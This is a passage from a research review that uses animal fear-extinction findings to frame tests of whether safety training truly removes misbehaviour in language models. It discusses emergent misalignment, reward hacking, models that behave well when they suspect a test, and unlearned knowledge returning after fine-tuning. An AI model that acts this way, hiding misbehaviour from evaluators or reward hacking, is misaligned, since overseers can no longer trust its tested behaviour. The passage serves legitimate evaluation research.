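For a language model, context A is the kind of prompt in which the model learned the unwanted behaviour, and context B is the kind used in safety fine-tuning. An ABA test uses context A again, while an ABC test uses a kind of prompt found in neither set of training data. Either change can also affect the model's answers for reasons unrelated to safety training.

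| Change | Example | Other reasons for a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Ask for the answer inside a Python string | The model writes code instead of answering |
| Language | Make the same request in Welsh | The model knows the language poorly |
| Task | Give the model tools and a job to finish instead of a question | The model lacks the skill to do the job |
| Role | Tell the model to play a character | The role itself calls for bad behaviour |

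To rule these out, the tester needs to run other models in the same changed context. The base model, which was never trained on the unwanted behaviour, shows whether the new prompt produces it by itself. Fine-tuning of any kind can change how a model responds to a format that filled its training data. A copy of the base model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data in the same format shows how large that change is. The tester should also keep the model from just before safety fine-tuning, because its rate of the behaviour in the new context is the baseline for measuring any reduction.

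Let S be the rate of the behaviour in the safety-trained model and R the rate in a reference model. The renewal is then

(S in the new context − S in the usual context) − (R in the new context − R in the usual context)

If a role-play prompt raises the rate from 1 to 9 per cent in the safety-trained model and from 0 to 6 per cent in the reference, the renewal is the 8-point rise minus the 6-point rise, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting the reference model's rise makes the same correction as playing an unfamiliar tone in box C.

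For knowledge from pretraining, testers rarely have a true base model, meaning an otherwise identical model trained without the material. They can still measure how often the model from before refusal training complies in the new context. Comparing this rate with the refusal-trained model's rate shows how much refusal carried over. It can't distinguish an ability to answer that survived refusal training from one the model would have had without the material.

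Two details can spoil the comparison. Some chat software inserts a standard system prompt, the instruction that precedes the user's message, when the tester leaves it blank. If the software also inserted that prompt during fine-tuning, the "neutral" test takes place in the training context. Unusual prompts also produce more incoherent answers. If the tester drops these, the misbehaviour rate can rise simply because it is calculated from fewer answers, so testers should ideally report the rate out of all answers as well.

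### Bad training followed by good examples

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the model experiment closest to an ABA design. The experiment builds on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For instance, a model fine-tuned on programming answers that contain undisclosed security flaws may also begin to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

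Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on this insecure code and then, in separate runs, on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. They asked eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and took 100 answers to each from three separately trained models. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and they counted answers below 30 as misaligned. In half of the test, they used a system prompt instructing the model to put its answer inside a Python string. Coding was context A, ordinary conversation was context B, and the Python instruction brought back part of context A.

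After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding cue, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The paper reports this as ten times the rate without the cue, but elsewhere gives the uncued rate as 0.1 per cent, which would make it about four times. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

The misalignment rate before the good examples matters just as much. In an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when the prompt suggested coding. In another part of *Conditional misalignment*, models trained on a mixture with 90 per cent insecure code did so 25 per cent of the time with the same Python cue. Neither cued rate comes from exactly the same models and prompts as the 0.41 per cent, but both suggest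 that more than 98 per cent of the cued misalignment had gone. The good examples reduced misalignment in the coding context too, although they never mentioned code in that format.

That remainder is also based on few answers. Three models answered each of eight questions 100 times, giving 2,400 answers, so 0.41 per cent is about ten answers, all from two of the questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Dubiński and colleagues did not regard very similar rates as clear conditional misalignment. In that case, GPT-4o had learned from insecure code that users had explicitly requested for teaching, and it gave 0.3 per cent misaligned answers with a classroom cue and 0.4 per cent with a coding template.

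Several replications make chance a less likely explanation. GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers under the coding cue after 10,000 good examples, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 did so even after about 43,000. The effect also appeared with a different set of good examples and with other coding prompts. A model trained on the 10,000 good examples but no insecure code would be a better baseline than unmodified GPT-4o, because it would show whether the good examples themselves had made the model sensitive to the Python format.

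A usual safety check with only plain questions would have missed the remaining misalignment. The trained model did about as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, whereas models that openly show emergent misalignment get only 47.4 per cent right.

### A larger return in agentic tasks

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, found a much bigger difference between contexts in a more realistic setting. The models in the study had learned to *reward hack*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, and had also become misaligned more generally. The researchers then gave them safety training with human feedback on prompts that resembled ordinary chat.

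After safety training, the misalignment disappeared from tests that looked like chat but persisted in *agentic* tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a series of actions. On some tests, up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained. The sequence also matched extinction, because the misbehaviour came before the safety training.

The results are so far from the 0.41 per cent that no single figure can describe how much behaviour safety training hides. Seventy per cent is the worst result among several tests, while 0.41 per cent is an average over eight questions. The tasks also differ. The Python cue changes how the model should present its answer to a conversational question, but an agentic task changes what the model has to do, and chat training may contain very little that applies to it. A tester who changes only the wording of a request could therefore miss a large return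 of the behaviour that a change of task would reveal.

### Mixed training data

Most of the larger percentages in *Conditional misalignment* come from experiments without an extinction stage. In one, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 learned from a mixture of insecure code and good conversation. With 20 per cent insecure code, the coding cue produced 22.3 per cent misaligned answers in GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent in GPT-4.1. Without the cue, the rates stayed below 0.4 and 2.1 per cent respectively for every mixture up to 90 per cent insecure code. Even with 5 per cent insecure code, the cue produced some misaligned answers.

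The equivalent for a rat would be alternating trials in which the tone comes with a shock in one box and without one in another. The rat would learn from the start that the box matters, so it would have no general fear of the tone for extinction to remove. Training likewise gave the models good and bad examples in different formats, so they did not have to learn bad behaviour everywhere before confining it to code.

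In another experiment, the harmful training examples differed from the ordinary ones in subject instead of format. The training data contained ordinary recipes for dishes without fish and poisonous recipes for dishes with fish. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 per cent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even to plain questions.

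These results matter to developers, who may unknowingly have a few bad examples in a large training set. They are poor evidence about whether later safety training removes what a model has already learned. Averaging over questions can also mislead a tester. GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers to some questions with a moderate share of insecure code in its training data than with a high share, so more bad training did not always produce a stronger response to the cue.

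### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also try to prevent the unwanted learning from spreading. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ask for the unwanted trait in a system prompt added to the training data, then leave the prompt out after training. In their simplest example, all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If the system prompt during training is "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English but still often uses capitals. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and two other kinds of data.

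Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training does less to change the model's behaviour across all contexts. Animals show a similar effect, called *blocking*. If a light already predicts a shock with a strength of 0.9, the prediction error is only 0.1 when a tone is added. With a learning rate of 0.2, the tone gains 0.02 in strength on the first trial, instead of the 0.2 it would gain without the light. The tone stays weak because the light already predicts most of the shock, not because of extinction.

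If inoculation works by blocking, the behaviour should also remain under the inoculation prompt, and it does. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a set of innocuous personal questions whose answers together match Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained GPT-4.1 models called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the prompt used the distinctive answer format from training. Most models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did. But when the researchers put that prompt back, the rate was close to 100 per cent.

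Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", up to 90 per cent of the time in some models but never in others. In reference models, which were trained without inoculation, this second prompt raised the rate from 31 to 69 per cent, so some of its effect is unrelated to inoculation. The inoculation prompt itself lowered the rate to zero in the reference models, so the same objection doesn't apply to it.

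Insecure code requested for teaching works in much the same way, because the user's explanation makes the bad code unsurprising. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data seemed well behaved on plain questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar classroom explanation. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either kind of prompt. GPT-4o gave the null result described above, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

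The rate of misaligned answers also depends on who wrote the training answers. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that allowed them. When later given the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to the eight general questions 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment, training on self-written answers lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4 to 2.1 per cent but hardly changed Qwen3-32B's. Including the written reasoning that led to the answers also lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B.

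These differences are relevant to Claude, because MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that Anthropic had begun using inoculation prompting in its training. They found that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and reasoning. They measured the reduction without the inoculation prompt, so it doesn't show how much misalignment the prompt, or something like it, would bring back.

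One response is to use a prompt unlike anything an ordinary user would write. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a new token and first trained a model on documents that associate it with permitted bad behaviour. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the system prompt. When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model fine-tuned with similar system prompts but not first trained on the documents. Misalignment on other subjects was 0.17, compared with 0.41. But prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts still raised misalignment when the token was absent. The method did no better than ordinary inoculation prompting, and the result did not replicate reliably in a smaller model and a larger one.

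### Training that carries over

If a developer knows which cue brings a behaviour back, the obvious remedy is to train the model with that cue present. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with three inoculated models, training each to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as it gave without the prompt. Misaligned answers under the prompt fell to nearly zero, and paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt also had little effect.

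In animal terms, this is extinction in context A itself, and the paraphrases test whether it spreads to neighbouring contexts. The result is better than any in the inoculation experiments above, but the test could easily miss a small remainder of the misaligned behaviour. Each measurement used 40 answers, five to each of eight questions. If none of the 40 is misaligned, the model's true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A tester would need about 730 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one misaligned answer at a rate of 0.41 per cent. Gautam and colleagues also knew the cue, whereas a developer who doesn't know about a few bad examples in the training data has no such prompt to restore.

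Other training has changed behaviour in situations quite different from those in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied older Claude models that misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour in the fictional ones to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also reduced misbehaviour, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

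Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour, as one would expect if the training were tied to its context. This makes the success of the advice training more impressive, because it shows that good behaviour can carry over to new contexts. It doesn't show that an earlier tendency had gone, because nobody first taught the models the misbehaviour and then compared them with models that had never learned it.

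Training on reasons may also do more than add contexts. A rat that undergoes extinction in four boxes has still learned about boxes, and a fifth may be different. Advice about dilemmas can apply wherever a model recognises a dilemma, whatever the format. But whether it does has to be tested, preferably with tasks as different from chat as those used by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

### When the model recognises the test

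Even when a tester changes the language, format and task, the model is still taking a test. Safety tests often have telltale features, such as an oddly convenient temptation or a company that doesn't exist. If the examples used in safety training share those features, the model may learn to behave well when they are present. Being tested would then be part of the extinction context, and changing the format would not take the model out of it.

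Suppose, for illustration, that in 96 per cent of test cases a model considers the possibility that it is being tested. It never misbehaves in those cases, but does in 5 per cent of the others. Testers would then find misbehaviour in only 0.2 per cent of all cases. If the model never suspected a test when dealing with real users, it would misbehave with them in 5 per cent of cases, 25 times as often. Looking only at the test cases where the model does not consider this possibility is a limited remedy, because a thousand cases would include only about 40 of them, and there would be a 13 per cent chance that none of the 40 showed misbehaviour.

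Even if a model often recognises tests, that may not be why it behaves well. It might behave just as well elsewhere, or it might consider that it could be in a test but still treat the situation as real. Comparing cases where the model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't can't settle the question either, because scenarios that look artificial probably differ in other ways too. A better experiment would keep the task the same and vary only the signs that it is a test, for example by replacing an invented company and its files with material from real use. Before comparing rates of misbehaviour, the tester would check that the model recognised the test less often, since otherwise the context would have hardly changed.

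## Testing after a delay or unrelated training

A rat's extinguished fear can return, even in the box where extinction took place, if the experimenter waits long enough before testing. This is called spontaneous recovery. A language model with fixed weights does not change during a wait, so a tester needs a substitute for the delay. The right substitute depends on why waiting affects animals.

### How recovery grows with time

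Quirk (2002) tested rats up to 14 days after extinction and found that fear rose quickly over the first few days, then more slowly. Rajagopal and Polk's simulation of the brain's fear circuit, described in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (2024), produces a similarly shaped curve.

Fear returned more slowly in a later experiment. Haubrich, Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, taught rats to fear a box, with no tone or other signal. The next day the rats spent 30 minutes in the box without shocks, and they froze little when tested a day later. Groups of six to nine rats had a second test 7, 14, 21 or 28 days after that. Fear had returned at 21 and 28 days, but not at 7 or 14. Seeing no recovery after two weeks therefore doesn't show that the fear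 has gone.

Repeated testing can also prevent the recovery it is meant to detect. In another of Haubrich and colleagues' experiments, 14 rats went back to the box for three minutes on days 7, 14 and 21. Their fear had not increased by day 28, but fear had increased in 10 rats that stayed in their cages. The same short visits did not reduce fear in rats that had never undergone extinction, so the visits seem to have strengthened existing extinction learning.

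Research on people is no clearer about timing. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered 242 studies in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* and found that the most common delay was about 24 hours. They suggest that this delay may also produce the strongest effects, but if recovery simply grew with time, longer delays would produce stronger ones. The studies differed too much for a combined estimate, and Anderson and colleagues note that no one has yet established how the length of the delay affects recovery.

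### Why waiting brings the response back

Bouton holds that passing time changes the context. If so, a test three weeks after extinction takes place outside the extinction context, even in the same box.

The rival explanation is that inhibition fades while the original learning lasts. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* simulates this by shrinking negative strengths by 0.2 per cent at each time step. Over 1,000 steps, a box's strength fades from −0.5 to about −0.07, so the response to a tone in that box, whose own strength is still 0.5, rises from 0 to 0.43.

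An experiment by Hendersen supports this explanation. Animals learned that one cue signalled danger and another signalled safety. They feared the danger cue as much after 35 days as after one day, but by then the safety cue reduced that fear less. The result also fits Bouton's account if safety learning depends more on context than danger learning does.

When one animal undergoes extinction of two cues at different times and is then tested with both together, the cue with the older extinction recovers more. This is hard to explain by fading inhibition. If the inhibition belongs to the box, it affects both cues equally, so its fading can't explain the difference. Recovery in Haubrich and colleagues' rats is also hard to explain this way, because the box itself was the cue. In the simplest version of the theory, the box has a single strength, which extinction would have reduced to zero, leaving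 no inhibition to fade.

Rajagopal and Polk's model deals with the first problem. Extinction creates a separate safety memory for each cue, which the extinction context helps to activate. The context's links to these memories decay, while the cues' links to fear remain. The link to an older safety memory has had longer to decay, so fear of its cue should recover more. However, the context's links to fear also decay, so the model does not explain the growing fear in Haubrich and colleagues' rats. It also does not predict how long recovery takes, because Rajagopal and Polk chose the decay rate to make recovery complete after 21 days.

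*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* proposes an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Four groups of animals would undergo extinction and then be tested immediately or after a delay, in the same box or a different one. With the strengths above, waiting should raise the response in the extinction box from 0 to 0.43. In a different box, the response should be 0.5 with or without the delay, because the inhibition is tied to the extinction box. If time is a separate context, waiting could increase the response in both boxes.

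The experiment would need a moderate level of fear. If the change of box alone brought the response close to its maximum, waiting could add little, and the result would wrongly favour fading inhibition. The researchers who proposed the experiment in 2022 knew of no such test. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) cites experiments on learned actions in which a delay and a change of context together produced more recovery than either alone. This is some evidence that time acts as a context, although fear may behave differently from learned actions.

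### A substitute for waiting

The two explanations suggest different tests for a language model. If time acts as a context, a tester can imitate a delay with a prompt that gives a later date or mentions unfamiliar recent events. This is another changed-context test and requires no training. If inhibition fades, the tester needs a way to weaken the effect of safety fine-tuning without reteaching the old behaviour. The closest equivalent is further training on data unrelated to that behaviour, which many released models also undergo when users adapt them.

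Unrelated fine-tuning differs substantially from a delay. Fine-tuning changes the weights in a direction that depends on the data, whereas the experimenter teaches a rat nothing new while it waits in its cage. No number of training steps corresponds to a week, and a higher learning rate can change the result as well as the speed. The new data may also teach the target behaviour or a general habit of answering questions. Or they may damage knowledge that safety fine-tuning had left intact, so that the behaviour does not return even though safety fine-tuning had not removed it. If the behaviour does return, the tester learns that further training can restore it, which is different from a return with time alone.

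### Forgetting that reverses itself

Unrelated training can revive old learning even in very small networks. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026) cites experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, including those in "Unicycling Helps Your French", in which training on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones. The paper also reports a similar effect in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and traces its cause.

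The researchers trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two sets of people, A and B, until it could recall all the facts. For each question, such as a person's home town, the answers for set A came from one half of the possible answers and those for set B came from the other half. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of facts about set A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts, then partly recovered as it learned them, although the fine-tuning data contained no facts about A. Later it declined again, slowly and permanently. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start.

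A simpler network goes through the same stages, and its equations show why. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

where μ is a component that all the keys share, eᵢ is particular to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Any two keys overlap by about α. When training on one fact changes the network's internal state for that fact, it also changes the state for every other fact, in proportion to the overlap.

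At first the network spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers. All the correct answers lie in B's half, so the errors agree with one another, and the state h of every old fact moves the same way:

dh/dt = −α δ̄

Here δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. This shared shift favours every answer in B's half, so those answers outrank the answers to A's questions. The network still has the A answers, because even at the lowest point it ranks the correct answer first among those in A's half for most A facts.

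The recovery depends on normalization, a step that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. If the shared shift has size s and the part particular to a fact has size σ, the particular part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the rescaled state. When σ is 1 and s is 3, this fraction is 0.32. Early in training, this shrinkage helps because the particular parts for the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift obscures them, so training starts to reduce the shift. If s falls back to 1, the fraction rises to 0.71. The fall in s also makes the A facts readable again. When the researchers removed the normalization, the collapse was permanent.

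The slow decline occurs because each new fact also makes small changes that affect some old facts more than others, and these changes build up. In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the output scores for A's facts eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

Recall did not recover in a more realistic test. The researchers first fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on invented people with random employers, cities, countries and languages. Its recall of facts from pretraining collapsed, recovered and then eroded, as before. When they instead used real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts did not recover, even after the model could recall every new one. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not reverse it.

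Most of the old facts had nevertheless survived. The researchers recovered them by taking the total change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and subtracting its single strongest direction. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The failure is better established than its explanation, because the invented people and the real products differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

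Refusal training may resemble the products more than the invented people. Most refusals begin similarly, so a shared shift towards refusing would stay useful while the training continued. More refusal training would then not bring the old answers back, but training on something else might, because the shift would no longer help. The study did not test refusals, so this is only a prediction from its mechanism. The rise and fall of recall gives testers a reason to measure at several points during the extra training, since an answer that is missing after 100 steps may be back after 1,000.

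### Harmless fine-tuning after unlearning

Early evidence seemed to show almost conclusively that unrelated training could reverse unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used RMU and a gradient-ascent method called LLMU to try to make two language models forget biology, then trained the models for 1,000 steps on general web text. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice biology questions the models answered correctly.

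| Model and method | Original model | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 64.6 | 7.4 | 64.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 64.6 | 9.7 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 69.6 | 11.7 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 69.6 | 13.6 | 69.5 |

In most cases, 100 steps of training on general text were enough for a complete recovery. The models are unlikely to have learned that much biology from so little text, so most of the knowledge had probably survived.

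However, the scores after unlearning exaggerate the models' apparent loss of knowledge. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, but the models scored lower because they often gave no usable answer. When the Llama model with LLMU did answer, it was right 57 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement after training on web text may have come from the models giving usable answers more often. Doshi and Stickland also did not give the original models the same extra training, which would have shown how much it changed the scores of a model with nothing to recover.

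Results from image generators are more mixed. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, used several methods to stop Stable Diffusion from drawing guns, then fine-tuned each version on four photographs of a dog. The basic rate at which guns came back rose from 2 to 24 per cent with an erasure method called ESD and from 0 to 14 per cent with Co-Erasing, but only from 8 to 10 per cent with UCE. Tests with prompts designed to get round the erasure gave conflicting results. For ESD, the rate rose from 20 to 51 per cent in one such test but fell from 47 to 24 per cent in another, which on its own would suggest that the dog photographs had strengthened the erasure.

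Recovery also depended on which parts of the network the erasure had changed. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to leave some attention heads, the small components that relate the prompt to the image, close to their original state, and they developed a method that keeps 30 of these heads unchanged during erasure. After the dog training, the basic rate was 6 per cent with this protection and 34 per cent without it. Protecting 30 random heads did just as well on this measure, at 4 per cent, but on one of the tests with specially designed prompts the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 16 per cent when the method selected the heads. The main comparison doesn't include the original image model after the same dog training, so we can't tell how much that training changes the drawing of guns in general.

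*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this control can matter in language models. The researchers measured how often models refused harmful requests, including requests with additions meant to defeat the refusal, before and after retraining them. They call the retraining benign, but its data came from the forget set, so it was not unrelated training. The study did include the original models.

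| Model | Refusals before retraining (%) | Refusals after (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 62.9 | 54.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, gradient ascent | 79.6 | 57.7 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 79.6 | 70.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 86.9 | 78.6 | 8.3 |

Refusals fell in both models unlearned with gradient ascent. The original Llama model lost as many refusals as the unlearned one, so the Llama result is no evidence that unlearning came undone. In the unlearned Qwen model, refusals fell by 22 points, about 14 more than in the original. Another measure, however, a score for how harmful the answers were, rose slightly more in the unlearned Llama model than in the original.

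Comparison with the original model isn't enough to tell whether the extra training taught the behaviour from scratch, so the tester also has to give the same training to a never-trained reference. Suppose an unlearned model answers 10 per cent of the questions on a subject before the extra training and 50 per cent after it. If the never-trained reference rises from 10 to 12 per cent, nearly all of the unlearned model's gain comes from learning that had survived. If the reference rises to 48 per cent, nearly all of the gain comes from the new data. If the same training lowers the original model's score from 70 to 55 per cent, that would suggest the unlearned model had recovered nearly as much as it could. Without such comparisons, a tester can easily report a recovery that never happened, as nearly occurred in the search for spontaneous recovery in DeltaNet.

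Li and colleagues' language-model paper also cites work in which quantization brought back unlearned answers. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits. It doesn't teach the model anything, so in that respect it is closer to waiting than fine-tuning is. The original model and the never-trained reference need to be quantized in the same way, since quantization can change their answers too.

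### When refusing stops paying

Refusal training gives a language model a rewarded alternative to complying. Rajagopal and Polk's simulations of fear learning suggest that the effects of such training should last longer than those of plain extinction. When they paired the feared cue with a reward instead of presenting it alone, less than half as much fear returned after a simulated 21 days. The reward became lastingly linked to the cue itself, while the safety learning from extinction depended on the context and faded.

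Rewarding an alternative behaviour has its own weakness, resurgence. In Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues' experiment, 80 students played a computer game in which they defended the Spanish coast against enemy planes. For the first 12 trials, clicking one on-screen key destroyed the planes. For the next 24, only a second key worked, and the students largely switched to it. They were then tested either immediately or 48 hours later. In each of these groups, the second key still worked for half the students, and neither key worked for the other half.

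Students clicked the first key more when the second stopped earning rewards, although the first still earned nothing. They also clicked it more after the 48-hour delay, even when the second key still earned rewards. Students who had both the delay and the loss of reward clicked the first key 19.7 times a minute on average. The averages for the two groups with only one of these changes added up to 21.6, which was not significantly different. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues conclude that the effects add together, and suggest that time and the reward for the second key may both act as part of the extinction context. However, 20 students in each group may have been too few to detect a moderate departure from addition.

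Resurgence did not appear on the first test trial, because the students first had to discover that the second key had stopped working. A similar test for a model would therefore be further training that no longer rewards refusals, with regular checks on how often the model complies. A prompt telling the model that refusals no longer earn a reward would be a poor equivalent.

That training has to give responses different scores, because reinforcement learning works by comparing scores. If every response scored zero, including refusals and compliance, training would on average push the model in no direction. The nearest equivalent is to score refusals below everything else, without favouring compliance over a vague or off-topic answer. Fine-tuning on web text is a different test because it does not score the model's refusals at all, and retraining on the forget set is a third because it teaches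 the old material directly.

Compliance would rise somewhat simply because refusals became less frequent. Suppose a model refuses 98 per cent of the time, complies 1 per cent of the time and gives some other answer 1 per cent of the time. If training cuts refusals to 50 per cent and the remaining answers keep their proportions, compliance rises to 25 per cent. A reference model that had the same refusal training, but had never learned to comply, might start with 0.1 per cent compliance and 1.9 per cent other answers. The same cut in refusals would raise its compliance to only 2.5 per cent. The tester should therefore compare the share of non-refusals that comply in each model, and check whether that share grows as refusals stop being rewarded.

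## Testing with reminders and partial retraining

In reinstatement, a few shocks without the tone make a rat fear the tone again, although the shocks give it no new information about the tone. Researchers can run an equivalent test on a language model by retraining it on some of the material it was meant to forget, then asking it about the rest. If the model gives answers that the retraining could not have taught, it must have retained that information.

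### Reminding rats of the shock

Rescorla and Cunningham (1977), in *The erasure of reinstated fear*, measured fear by how far a tone interrupted rats that were pressing a bar for food. Their score was

A/(A + B)

where A is the rate of pressing during the tone and B the rate just before it. A rat that ignores the tone scores 0.5 and a rat that stops pressing scores 0, so a lower score means more fear.

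In one experiment, eight rats saw a flashing light repeatedly without any shock. They then heard a tone eight times with a shock and 16 times without. By the end of extinction they scored 0.48, which indicates almost no fear. The next day they got four half-second shocks with no signal. Fear returned when the tone next played, with a score of 0.16, but it had weakened by the second time, when the score was 0.30. Because the fear fades so quickly, an experimenter who uses the first few trials for something else could miss its return.

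The rats' responses to the light show that the shocks worked as a reminder. The light had never been paired with a shock, and the rats scored 0.43 for it even after the four stray shocks, so the shocks had not made them afraid of signals in general. The light is an imperfect never-trained reference, because a familiar, harmless light may be harder to fear than a new one.

A second comparison, with subjects that get no reminder, has to rule out spontaneous recovery. In another of Rescorla and Cunningham's experiments, rats that got reminder shocks scored 0.13 at the next tone, while rats that got none scored 0.46. This comparison matters even more with people. Sjouwerman and Lonsdorf (2020), in *Experimental boundary conditions of reinstatement-induced return of fear in humans*, put 171 people through fear learning and extinction, then gave each person four electric shocks, one or none. They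 found no evidence that the number of shocks mattered, and responses rose even in the people who got none. Without the no-shock group, the rise would have looked like reinstatement.

Where the shocks happen usually matters. Bouton et al. (2006) report that shocks in an unrelated place don't bring the fear back, and that a long stay in the box after the shocks prevents reinstatement. They conclude that the shocks make the box itself a signal of danger, and that the response to the tone depends on this. Rescorla and Cunningham had rejected that explanation because their rats pressed the bar as usual when no tone was playing, which frightened rats would not do, and because a long wait in the box before the test did not stop the fear from returning.

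*Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002) reports an exception to the usual pattern: rats that got the shocks in the extinction box later froze to the cue in a different box. In the same study, rats that had only encountered a stimulus in a box, and were later shocked there, also froze to it when tested elsewhere. Fear can apparently spread to a cue from the place where the rat encountered it. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a reminder causes no new learning, and needs the never-trained comparison to check.

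Rescorla and Cunningham also ran an experiment very similar to the test researchers now use on language models. Rats learned to fear both a light and a tone, and then went through extinction with both. When the experimenters paired the light with shock again, fear of the tone also returned. Shocks without the light had much the same effect. The rats were probably not confusing the two signals, because in a separate experiment, rats that already feared the light learned to fear the tone no faster than other rats.

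Rescorla and Cunningham proposed that extinction weakens the animal's memory of the shock as well as the tone's link to it. Every cue for the shock depends on that memory, so restoring it can revive several fears at once. In support, they found that presenting a different feared cue without a shock just before the test cancelled the reinstatement, while presenting a harmless light did not.

Extinction also seemed to remove more fear when it followed a reminder. Over four rounds, some rats heard the tone without shock the day after reminder shocks, and others heard it without any reminder shocks. The experimenters then paired the tone with shock once. At the next tone, the reminded rats scored 0.37 and the others 0.03, where a higher score means less fear, so the reminded rats had much less fear left to revive. A third group had the same number of shocks as the reminded rats, but the experimenters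 cancelled the reinstated fear before each tone. This group scored only 0.18, which suggests that the reminded rats' higher score was not only due to repeated shocks losing some of their force. A developer could try a similar test with a model by alternating partial retraining with further unlearning.

### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Retraining a model on a deleted fact and then asking for that fact shows little, because the retraining supplies the answer. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that are no help in guessing one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man. They first unlearned all the facts, then randomly divided them into two sets, T for retraining and V for testing. If retraining on T brings back V, the information in V must have come from the weights.

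They expected this to work because a method that hides facts is likely to hide them all in much the same way, so retraining on T should undo the hiding for T and partly for V. Because the facts are independent, a tester can also do more retraining. A tester who worries that the facts overlap can retrain on only a handful of them, which may not be enough to reveal what is left.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, mostly with Llama 3 8B, an open language model with eight billion weights.

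| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the twentieth century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, with the subjects grouped into ten categories that overlap little | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on biology and computer security that stand in for dangerous knowledge | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random years of birth | Fine-tuning just before the experiment |

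The retraining set T had 628 questions and the test set V had 157. For MMLU, T covered four categories and V a fifth, so the test facts came from different subjects than the retraining facts. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, because an unlearned fact should be gone in every format.

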